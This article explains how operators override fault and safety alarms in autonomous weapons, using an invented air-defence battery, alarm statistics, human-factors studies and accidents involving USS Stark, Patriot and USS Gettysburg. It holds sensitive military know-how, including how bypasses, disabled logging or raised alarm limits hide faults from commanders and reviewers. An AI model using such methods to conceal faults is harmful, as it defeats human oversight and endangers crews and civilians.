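# Operator override of fault and safety alarms in autonomous weapons

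## What the alarms are and what it means to override them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Its software checks the motors, ammunition, radar and data links, and raises an alarm when a check fails. On a training range, the crew would stop and look for the fault. In combat, stopping can do more harm than the fault would, so the commander (the person with authority over the weapon's use) may order the operator (the person at its controls) to suppress the alarm and carry on. Designers have to decide beforehand whether the weapon will obey that order fully, partly or not at all. The choice depends on what the alarm was about and on what would change inside the machine, which the word "suppress" leaves unclear.

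### Which weapons are autonomous

The definition above comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which categorizes weapons by who picks the target. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June 2026.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual target or specific group that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not any tank of a certain model. The weapon may do other tasks by itself, including tracking the target, timing the shot and homing in. The Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries a warhead and dives into its target, is an example. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how earlier versions could pursue a selected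 target after losing the radio link, but a human flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts "fire and forget" missiles in the same category, which many people call "human in the loop".

The Israeli Harpy drone is arguably an autonomous weapon. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing the particular transmitter. More recently, Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and it reportedly uses AI to find and strike targets with no operator in contact. An autonomous weapon need not use AI, however, and many military drones are not autonomous because a pilot makes every decision about force. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an autonomous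 weapon is distinctive because its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when, or where. That operator depends heavily on what the weapon reports about itself.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that can select and engage targets alone, but an operator watches it ("on the loop") and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as operator-supervised. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on every engagement, which would make the same drones semi-autonomous in the field. The category therefore depends partly on settings and standing orders. A crew can move a weapon from one category to another during a fight, and so can one of the alarms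 discussed below.

On 4 September 2026, a UN group of government experts adopted a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems by consensus. The Congressional Research Service had written in March that no agreed definition existed. The new definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this wording includes loose networks in which one sensor finds the target, another node checks it and a third fires, and in which the parts may change roles between engagements. If he is right, a fault in a distant radar may be a fault in the weapon, even when the launcher passes all its own tests.

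### Faults, alarms, interlocks and safe states

A fault is a defect or failure in the weapon's hardware, software or data. The U.S. Department of Defense uses the broader term "failure" for any real or perceived loss of intended function, whether the cause is a coding error, a human mistake, jamming, a decoy or a situation nobody foresaw. The difference matters for anyone relying on alarms, because a self-test can find a burnt-out circuit but may find nothing wrong when a decoy fools a healthy sensor, and the weapon then fails without raising an alarm.

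Under the same definition, the Department takes minimising failures to mean reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. It expressly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. American policy therefore does not support the idea that a weapon should stop at the first sign of trouble.

The directive does not define an alarm, an interlock or a safe state. Engineers who run refineries and factories have defined alarm terms in more detail, and most of those terms apply to weapons too. An alarm is a signal from the weapon that it has detected a fault or an unsafe condition. ISA, the automation engineers' society, states in its standard for industrial alarm systems that their function is to notify operators of abnormal conditions or malfunctions and support their response. An alarm protects people only if someone or something acts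 on it.

An interlock is a device or software check that blocks an action until a safety condition is met, such as the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. A safe state is the condition that designers choose for the weapon to fall back to when it cannot operate safely. The directive describes a similar idea without using the term. It says that a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must either end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. During an attack, stopping is quite different from waiting for a human, and which one is safe depends on the incoming threat.

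### An invented example

In this invented case, an air-defence battery guards an airfield beside a town. It has a radar, a control cabin and several launchers. The commander has put it in automatic mode, so it selects and engages incoming aircraft and missiles while the operator in the cabin watches and can stop any engagement. That makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense specifically provides for such weapons to defend manned installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot.

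A raid of drones and cruise missiles begins. Within a minute the battery raises three alarms.

- **Overheating motor.** The motor that turns the first launcher towards its targets is running hot. If the temperature keeps rising, a cut-out will stop the motor.
- **Possible misfire.** The second launcher has sent a missile the command to fire, and the missile has not left. It may be dead, or it may ignite late, and soldiers are reloading nearby. An interlock blocks all further firing from that launcher.
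- **Failed IFF self-test.** Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio challenge and reply by which a weapon recognises friendly aircraft or vehicles. With the test failed, an interlock will take the battery out of automatic mode, and the operator will have to approve every shot.

The commander, with more drones on the radar than the operator could approve one at a time, orders all three alarms suppressed.

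### Who is at risk

The three alarms are lumped together in the order as one nuisance, but they differ in who gets hurt if the crew ignores a correct alarm. Sorting them by that difference is more useful than sorting them by which component broke.

The overheating motor endangers the machine. At worst, the motor burns out and the battery loses a launcher. The armed force that owns the launcher bears that loss, and the commander is well placed to weigh it against the missiles that the launcher might stop in the next ten minutes.

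In a misfire, the crew are the ones at risk. They serve under the commander's orders and have already accepted considerable danger, but the soldiers by the launcher can only move away from the missile if somebody tells them about the misfire. If someone in the cabin clears the warning from the panel, those soldiers may have no other way to find out.

The IFF failure endangers outsiders, meaning civilians and friendly forces outside the battery. An aircraft that gives no reply may be hostile, or it may be friendly with a broken transponder. If the battery's own equipment is suspect, it may also be a friendly aircraft that answered the challenge correctly but still appears on the operator's screen as not having replied. Firing on it could be what U.S. Department of Defense policy calls an "unintended engagement," the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not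 mean to target. Other faults can also endanger outsiders. For example, a battery with corrupted position data might misplace the no-fire zone over the town.

The alarms also leave the operator different amounts of time to act. OPC Foundation's *Alarms*, part of an industrial standard for exchanging data between machines, gives each alarm a timeline in which, if nobody acts, the process eventually crosses a threshold and the consequences begin. The operator can watch the motor's temperature climb and guess how many minutes are left. Nobody in the cabin can say when a late ignition would come, if it comes at all. The IFF fault does no harm until a friendly aircraft flies into range, and then the operator may have a few seconds to act.

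The classes overlap. A motor fire could spread to a loaded missile, which turns a machine alarm into a crew alarm. Heeding an alarm can also endanger people, since a launcher that stops to protect its motor may let a cruise missile through to the town. Sorting alarms by who is at risk if the crew ignores them is therefore only a first step, because it does not determine whether an override is wrong.

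### Five commands under one name

An override is any operator command that makes the weapon act against its own alarm or interlock. The directive uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, saying that the operator of a supervised weapon can "override operation of the weapon system", meaning stop it. In the invented battery, the commander wants an override that keeps the weapon operating.

"Suppress" is no clearer. OPC Foundation's *Terms and definitions* uses "suppression" when the system determines by its own logic that an alarm should not occur, and "shelving" when an operator temporarily hides a nuisance alarm. A commander shouting "suppress" across a cabin has neither definition in mind and could mean any of five commands. The table shows what each command leaves in place when an operator uses it alone, on a weapon whose designers have kept the five commands separate.

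| Command | Does the weapon still detect the fault? | What does the operator see or hear? | What happens to the protective action? | What goes into the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Yes | The alarm, marked as seen | It stays active | The alarm and the acknowledgement |
| Silence | Yes | No sound, no warning on the display, or neither | It stays active | The alarm and the silencing |
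| Bypass | Yes | The alarm | It stays off until someone restores it | The alarm and the bypass |
| Continue despite the alarm | Yes | The alarm | It lifts for the action ordered, then returns | The alarm and the order |
| Stop recording the alarm | Yes | The alarm | It stays active | Nothing further about the alarm |

An operator who acknowledges an alarm reports only that they have noticed it. The OPC Foundation uses a separate term, "confirm", for the operator's report that someone has taken corrective action. Acknowledging is not strictly an override, because the weapon keeps acting on the alarm as before. It belongs on the list because an operator ordered to "clear that alarm" may only acknowledge it, and the commander may believe the operator did more.

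Silencing an alarm can cause a worse misunderstanding, because it stops the alarm from sounding or showing while the protection behind it stays active. Industrial systems let operators silence, or "shelve", alarms so that many minor ones do not hide an important one, and the OPC Foundation specifies that a shelved alarm remains fully functional. But suppose the operator silences the motor alarm and the commander takes the quiet to mean that the launcher will keep turning. The cut-out is still active, so the launcher could stop in the middle of the raid with no visible or audible warning.

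A commander who wants the launcher to keep turning whatever the temperature is ordering a bypass, which switches off the protective action that the fault would otherwise trigger. Some military equipment has a built-in mode for this, called battleshort, which bypasses certain safety features so that a mission is not interrupted. A bypass does not by itself hide anything from the crew, and the alarm can stay lit throughout.

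An order to continue despite the alarm is narrower than a bypass of the interlock. Suppose the operator sees an incoming object that does not answer the IFF challenge but has the speed and course of a cruise missile. An order to continue allows the battery to engage that one object. The failed self-test stays on the display, and the interlock applies again afterwards. Bypassing the interlock would leave the battery in automatic mode, able to fire on any aircraft it classed as hostile for not replying, until someone remembered to restore the protection. If an alarm has no interlock, the crew can continue without changing anything on the machine.

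The last command stops the log, which removes later evidence of which faults the weapon had detected and when. It does almost nothing for the battery during the raid, unless the computer is so overloaded that writing the log slows it down. The nearest industrial term, "disable", covers more. Under the OPC Foundation's definition, the system does not generate the alarm even though the condition behind it is present, so the alarm is neither displayed nor recorded. Changing the alarm's limit is a less noticeable way to get the same result. If the operator raises the temperature at which the motor alarm sounds, the alarm may clear although the motor is as hot as before. The OPC Foundation recommends that every such change generate an audit event, an entry that records the change.

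Two terms from law and policy are relevant to the commander's order. Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to be answerable for what it does. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls it an urgent need, while Just Security considers it ambiguous. Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his or her control.

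The operator in the invented battery has three alarms, five possible commands for each, and a one-word order from the commander. If the operator only silences the alarms, the second launcher stays locked and the battery drops out of automatic mode while the raid is still coming in. Bypassing all three keeps the launchers firing, one of them next to a missile that may still ignite, and the battery keeps choosing targets with an IFF set that has failed its self-test.

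## How fault alarms work and why operators stop believing them

The commander in the hypothetical battery wants the IFF alarm suppressed. Whether that is reckless depends partly on the probability that the IFF set has really failed, which is lower than most people would guess. When a fault is rare, even a good self-test for it produces mostly false alarms. Crews who use such a test learn to discount its alarms, and they may keep doing so in a fight where an alarm is much more likely to be right.

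### From sensor to alarm

Most alarms begin with a measurement. A sensor on the launcher's motor turns heat into a voltage, and software converts the voltage into a temperature. When a fault can't easily be measured, engineers write a built-in test, a routine that exercises a component and compares the result with the known correct one. The battery's IFF set, for example, might feed itself an artificial reply and check that its receiver decodes it. Some tests run when the crew switches the equipment on, some run continuously in the background, and some run only when an operator requests them. Thorough tests often take the equipment out of use, so a battery under attack will probably rely on quick ones.

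The system then checks whether the reading is plausible. A motor casing cannot go from 60 to 400 degrees in a tenth of a second, so a reading that does so points to a loose wire or a dead sensor, and the alarm should report a sensor fault rather than a motor fault. Such checks catch gross errors but miss smaller ones, such as a sensor that has drifted by fifteen degrees.

To catch drift, designers fit more than one channel, each with its own sensor, wiring and processing. If two channels disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which. With three, it can use the two that agree and flag the third. This assumes that the channels fail separately, but three temperature sensors on one faulty power supply may all give the same wrong reading.

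Finally, engineers have to pick a threshold. Suppose they choose 120 degrees and require three consecutive readings above it, so that a single electrical spike doesn't set off the alarm. The three-reading rule delays the alarm slightly. The 120-degree threshold is a bigger problem because healthy and failing motors overlap in temperature. A healthy motor that has been turning a launcher on a hot afternoon can run hotter than a failing one on a cold night. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, and a higher one misses some failing motors. Better sensors shrink the overlap, but moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

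### What a learned target recogniser adds

The checks described so far detect broken parts, but an autonomous weapon that identifies targets with AI can go wrong even when every part works. A learned target recogniser is a program, usually a neural network, that developers train on labelled examples, such as radar returns or camera images, instead of writing rules for each type of aircraft. For each new input, it produces a confidence score for each class it was trained to recognise, such as 0.97 for cruise missile, 0.02 for drone and 0.01 for light aircraft.

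A fault alarm that hands the decision to the operator whenever the top score falls below, say, 0.9 can miss objects that the training data left out. In the usual design, the scores must add up to one across the classes in the training data. An air ambulance of a type missing from that data has no class of its own, so the network has to divide the whole score among the classes it has, and it may put nearly all of it on one of them.

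A recogniser can also be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the identifications it scores at 0.9 are right. But its makers can establish this only for inputs like those they tested it on. Snow on the ground or an enemy who has studied the recogniser can spoil the calibration.

Engineers therefore add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, usually called an out-of-distribution detector. One design measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. Another measures how much several separately trained networks disagree. Both designs produce a number, so engineers must set a threshold for raising an alarm.

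Researchers commonly report how detectors of unfamiliar inputs perform at the threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs through. At that setting, the detector flags one familiar input in twenty. If one aircraft in a thousand is truly unfamiliar, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every unfamiliar aircraft. Crews would not tolerate that for long. The designers could make the detector less sensitive, but then more unfamiliar aircraft would pass as familiar, starting with those that most resemble something in the training data. The recogniser is also most likely to misidentify those aircraft with confidence.

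### How often the IFF alarm is right

When a fault is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no fault, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct. Manufacturers tend to quote the hit rate (the share of real faults that set off the alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of checks on a healthy system that do). The commander needs to know what share of alarms are real, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. That share depends heavily on how common the fault is.

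Take a fairly good IFF self-test, with invented numbers. A fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The test detects 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy checks. Over 100,000 checks the results come out like this:

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about 4.5%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

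P(fault | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

If the battery tests itself every ten minutes, the crew will see about twenty false alarms and one true one each week, so they will learn from experience that most alarms are false.

The designers could raise the threshold. On the textbook assumption that readings from healthy and faulty sets follow bell curves of the same width, cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would lower the hit rate from 95% to about 73%. Alarms would then be right far more often, about 42% of the time. But the test would miss about 27 faults in 100 instead of 5, and each miss leaves the battery in automatic mode with an IFF set that does not work.

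The one-in-a-thousand figure can also mislead, because it averages over months of mostly quiet duty. Suppose a missile has just exploded near the antenna mast, and experience suggests that one IFF set in twenty fails after a blast like that. The same alarm from the same test is now right about 71% of the time. A crew that has learned to dismiss the alarm because it is usually false in peacetime would be making a bad mistake to dismiss it in the ten minutes after the blast.

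### What a second test is worth

One remedy is to run a second test that works in a different way. For example, the battery could send a challenge to a transponder that the airfield keeps at a known spot. Suppose this test is as accurate as the first and the two tests' errors are independent. The second test would also detect about 90 of the 95 real faults that set off the first alarm, but it would repeat only about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms. So when both tests indicate a fault, the fault is real in about 90 of 130 cases, or 69%.

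Odds make the same calculation easier to do in a hurry. Each failed test multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to roughly 1 to 21 after one failed test, and reach a little better than 2 to 1 after two. But if the interlock waits for both tests to fail before it takes the battery out of automatic mode, it will miss nearly 10 faults in every hundred instead of 5.

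Nearly all of the benefit of a second test depends on its false alarms being independent of the first test's, and even a small overlap removes much of it. Suppose that one in ten of the first test's false alarms comes from something that also trips the second, such as a dip in a shared power supply. A system that fails both tests then has a real fault only about 28% of the time. If half of the false alarms have a shared cause, the figure is about 8%. If all of them do, it is about 4%, the same as after one failed test, and the second test wastes the crew's time.

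A shared cause can also hide a fault. If both tests take their timing from the battery's clock and the clock is wrong, both may pass on an IFF set that no friendly aircraft can answer. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how well a weapon monitors itself. A designer who claims 69% has to show everything the two tests share, including the power supply and the clock.

### What people do with alarms that are usually wrong

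The arithmetic implies that sensible people will respond slowly to such alarms, and laboratory experiments have found that they do. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), participants did a tracking task while an automated detector issued warnings. They earned bonuses and paid penalties based on both their tracking accuracy and how fast they responded to warnings, and the experimenters varied the share of warnings that were true. When most warnings were true, people responded quickly. When few were, they mostly responded late. When the share was intermediate, response times clustered into fast and slow groups.

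These strategies were close to optimal for the payoffs on offer. Getty and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, but it is evidence against the idea that slow responses are simply a failure of discipline. If an alarm is right one time in twenty and answering it takes the operator away from something important, answering late can be the better policy. But that reasoning applies when the operator bears the consequences of both answering and delaying, as the participants did. When an operator ignores a true IFF alarm, the worst consequences fall on a friendly pilot.

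Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found that participants only partly adjusted their responses to a warning's validity and kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. Participants found these warnings hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the information being judged. If that carries over to weapons, an IFF fault mark drawn on each aircraft symbol would be harder to disregard than a lamp at the edge of the panel, whether or not the fault was real.

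Meyer's results also pointed to two kinds of trust, compliance (acting on an alarm when it sounds) and reliance (doing other work while it is silent). In principle, false alarms should damage only compliance, and missed faults should damage only reliance. If an alarm never misses a fault, the operator has no reason to check the gauges while it is silent, even if many of its alarms are false.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students and later dropped one student's results. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge's reading left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the reading left the safe range in half of them. One group had no help. The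 others had an aid that spoke a word aloud when it detected an unsafe reading, and the experimenters told them beforehand whether the aid was perfect and, if not, whether it would miss unsafe readings or raise false alarms.

| Aid | Failures announced, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 40 | Average response to a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
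| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better. The aid that was prone to false alarms announced every failure, but students who had it were slower and less accurate than those who had no aid. They still acted on the aid's alarms, reporting 93% of the failures it announced, apparently after checking the gauge themselves. They also went along with about a third of the false alarms.

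False alarms also damaged reliance, which the simple theory does not predict. For this group, silence always meant that nothing had failed, and the students knew it. But even in trials with no failure and no alarm, they kept the target centred less well than the group with the perfect aid, probably because they were still looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the whole device as unreliable. This fits an earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked participants' eyes during simulated drone missions and found that frequent false alerts drew their gaze to the system gauges and away from their other tasks.

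The direction of this effect probably carries over to a weapon crew, but its size could be quite different. The students were in no danger and their delay was about a second, but their bad alarm was right in 40 of 72 cases (56%), far more often than the battery's 4.5%.

Some evidence also supports tolerating a few false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied alerts on a cockpit display of nearby air traffic. They concluded that alerts prone to misses harm performance, and that a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved it. In a separate mine-detection experiment, where participants had both a human and an automated adviser, the rate of false alarms made no difference to their trust in the automation. The harm therefore depends on the task and on how many false alarms there are. But the invented IFF test gives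 about 400 false alarms for every miss, a hundred times the ratio that Wickens and Colcombe defend.

### False alarms in the F-35

The American F-35 fighter shows how far a real weapon can fall short of its designers' intentions. A pilot flies it and decides when to fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But it monitors nearly all of its own systems, and the Pentagon has tested that monitoring at length. The aircraft finished its initial operational test in September 2023, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which published its report in February 2024.

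The F-35 was allowed one false alarm every 50 hours but produced one every hour, according to Capaccio's *Declassified Pentagon F-35 study details reliability, security woes for America’s costliest weapon*, which drew on a redacted copy of the study. The figure covers automatic fault diagnosis, which mainly serves maintenance crews, so it does not mean that pilots saw a false cockpit warning every hour.

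The manufacturer and the Pentagon had been trying for years to fix the F-35's false alarms. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* quotes the test office on their attempts. Before the operational test began, the programme added software filters to stop known false alarms from generating repair orders, and it has refined them ever since. Many false alarms still get through, partly because new versions of software and hardware tend to bring new false alarms and the filters lag behind the updates. An autonomous weapon whose makers retrain its target recogniser every few months could have the same trouble. Each update would make some of what the crew had learned about which alarms to believe out of date.

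The filters also resemble the commander's order in the invented battery, except that an engineer sets them months in advance. A filter that is too broad removes a true alarm without anyone near the aircraft deciding to ignore it.

Official counts of false alarms can also be too low. Earlier in the programme, a maintenance supervisor who recognised a fault code as false could cancel it without opening a work order, and the programme then did not count it as a false alarm. Supervisors did this regularly because it saved time. Maintainers also often reran a built-in test to see whether a reported fault was real. This is a reasonable way to weed out momentary glitches, but it is far from an independent second test, because any persistent problem that misled the first test can mislead the rerun too.

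### Trusting a quiet panel

Operators can also err by assuming that no alarm means no fault. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes, giving the example of operators who fail to react. The habit is easy to fall into. In the table for the IFF test, only 5 of the 97,907 silent checks miss a fault, or about one in 20,000, so an operator who relies on silence will be right for years.

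In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid was prone to misses accepted its silence in only 5% of the trials in which it had missed a failure, and they caught the rest themselves. But they had known from the start that the aid would miss failures, and it missed 32 out of 40, so they had good reason to keep looking and plenty of practice. We should not expect the same vigilance from an operator whose panel has been right 20,000 times in a row.

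The one-in-20,000 figure covers only the faults the test is designed to detect. In live-fire tests of the F-35, a high-explosive round could break one of the attachments that hold the vertical tail, though the others held under normal flight loads. The cockpit warning system had no alert for this damage, so a pilot who then turned hard might have lost the tail without warning.

Missing fault records also make alarms seem less believable than they should. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* describes instabilities in the F-35's mission systems that may force the pilot to reset them in flight. The aircraft's maintenance software could not log these events automatically, and pilots typically did not enter them by hand. Anyone who estimates the fault rate from such a log will put it too low and, by Bayes' rule, will underestimate the probability that the next alarm is real.

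Another weakness of a panel that shows only alarms is that it looks the same whether the IFF set is working, the self-test has not run since morning, the link to the launcher is dead, or someone on the previous shift silenced the alarm. Designers can easily fix much of this by displaying the last test that passed and how long ago it ran, so that the operator can see when a test is overdue. This does little to reveal errors by the learned recogniser. If the recogniser mistakes an unfamiliar air ambulance for a cruise missile and the detector for unfamiliar inputs does not react, the operator will see a recent pass on every test and a confidence score of, say, 0.97.

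## Accidents in which warnings were silenced, ignored or absent

In experiments, people respond late to an alarm that is usually wrong. An operator on the American frigate USS Stark reportedly turned such an alarm off in 1987, and that night two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The alarm might not have sounded anyway, so the case is weaker evidence than it seems for building weapons whose alarms can never be suppressed. In the other accidents described here, the investigators did not report that anyone had suppressed an alarm. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft that their software had misclassified, a cruiser's captain fired on a friendly jet after weeks of IFF trouble, and another Patriot battery missed a missile because of a fault it could not detect.

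### The silenced alarm on USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf, well outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. An American radar aircraft was tracking an Iraqi fighter and passing its position to ships in the area. The Stark's captain told his tactical action officer, who ran the combat information centre in his absence, to watch the fighter closely. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation. The copy of his report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released omits nearly all of his opinions and many of his findings, but includes most of the timeline.

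| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | The Stark's own radar detects the fighter. |
| 21:03 | With the fighter 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asks to send it a standard warning. The tactical action officer answers, "No, wait." |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship. Nobody in the combat information centre notices. |
| 21:07 | The fighter launches a missile. A lookout reports a bright light, which the crew take for something on the surface. The tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain. |
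| 21:08 | The fighter launches another missile. The ship radios two warnings, and a sailor goes to arm the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that decoy a missile's radar. |
| 21:09 | The lookout calls "missile inbound", but the message does not reach the tactical action officer. The missiles hit 20 to 30 seconds apart. |

The Stark never fired a weapon or launched chaff.

The ship's SLQ-32 receiver, which picks up radar signals and identifies their source, should have detected the missiles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the operator at the main console had turned off the receiver's audible warning of incoming missiles. He later said it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. In this report's terms, he silenced the alarm, since a warning symbol could still appear on his screen. The account is specific and plausible but does not identify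 which inquiry it came from. The Navy and the House Armed Services Committee ran separate investigations, and the released text of Sharp's report for the Navy does not mention the audible alarm.

It is also unclear whether silencing the alarm made a difference. Neither of the two SLQ-32 operators saw a missile warning on the screen. If the receiver had failed to recognise the missiles, the audible alarm would not have sounded either. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the receiver's library of radar signals may have been flawed or out of date, a problem the Navy had admitted. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1993), an audit for the U.S. Congress, later found that the Navy had approved production of the SLQ-32 before correcting problems from its operational tests, and had put defective sets on ships. The audit was published six years after the attack and its finding concerns the SLQ-32 in general,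 so it doesn't settle how the Stark's set performed. Alternatively, the symbol may have appeared while the operator was answering a question from the tactical action officer, in which case an audible alarm might have alerted him.

The Stark also carried an autonomous weapon, a Phalanx gun that, in automatic mode, uses its own radar to find incoming missiles and fires at them without an order. But Sharp found that the gun was in standby throughout the attack. Its operator had left the room at 20:50 to go to the toilet and had not returned.

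The gun had also been intermittently failing one of its self-tests. Technicians later traced the failures to a badly connected wire in the gun's elevation circuit. The captain knew about the problem but did not file a casualty report, the Navy's notice that equipment is defective. His reasons were that the replacement part was already on order and that his combat systems officer had told him the gun worked in "Battle Short", a mode meant for emergencies. The crew had not fired the gun for training or calibration since 22 March, and they wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area.

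Nobody switched the gun on, so none of this shows that the loose wire caused any deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reports that unnamed officials were troubled that the Phalanx had given no alarm, because it should have done so even in manual mode. They relied on the captain's statement that the gun was in manual mode, which Sharp's finding contradicts.

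Sharp put most of the blame on the crew. He concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed" (quoted in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Los Angeles Times). The captain, Glenn Brindel, acknowledged deficiencies in the watch but denied that they were the main cause. He wrote in a letter that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised" (quoted in *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Los Angeles Times).

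Brindel may have been right about the electronics, but his crew knew without a missile alarm that a fighter was approaching, because they had tracked it on radar for about ten minutes. Three days earlier, when a similar Iraqi fighter approached the USS Coontz, the destroyer's crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the fighter, loaded a missile and armed the chaff launchers. The Stark's crew were more relaxed, and had some reason to be. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi missions of this kind in the previous nine months, and none had hit an American warship.

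### Friendly aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is the closest real counterpart to the invented battery. In automatic mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. One was Lieutenant Nathan White, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

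The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its classified inquiry. Patriot software had misidentified one of the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The summary doesn't mention anything that warned the crews of the error or establish whether a person approved either shot. The Board describes the operating procedure as "largely automatic" and says the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

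The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, so the two shootdowns amount to an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would be very hard to find in testing. A trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have about a 95% chance of showing no error at all. Yet if we count only the nine missiles and the two aircraft, nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly target. Enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights that even a low error rate made a large share of the engagements mistaken. The same effect makes most of the alarms false in the invented IFF example, but here a false positive resulted in a missile launch.

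IFF should have caught the mistakes. The Board found that Mode IV, the IFF mode then in use, had "performed very poorly". It was not surprised, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises, but it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. Because data links were also poor, a battery often could not compare its radar picture with those of other units, so the crew had little to check the software's classification against.

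The Board accepted that Patriot would need a largely automatic procedure against heavy missile attacks, but objected to using one where friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarized the findings more broadly, saying that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy.

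### Weeks of IFF faults on USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on an American F/A-18F in the Red Sea. The ship's systems tracked aircraft and helped the crew identify them, but the captain chose the target, so this was not an autonomous engagement. The jet had been on a refuelling mission, and a Standard Missile-2 reportedly brought it down, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that another missile missed a second F/A-18 by about 100 feet.

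The ship's identification equipment had been in trouble for some time. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of failures in the IFF system, which the strike group (the aircraft carrier and its escorts) had left essentially unaddressed. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was also dropping out regularly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists the IFF problems that investigators recorded:

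- out-of-date IFF returns on the display
- missing displays for Mode 5, a newer IFF mode than the one that failed in Iraq
- IFF data that did not match the tracks from the network that combines radar data across the group
- tracks that spiralled

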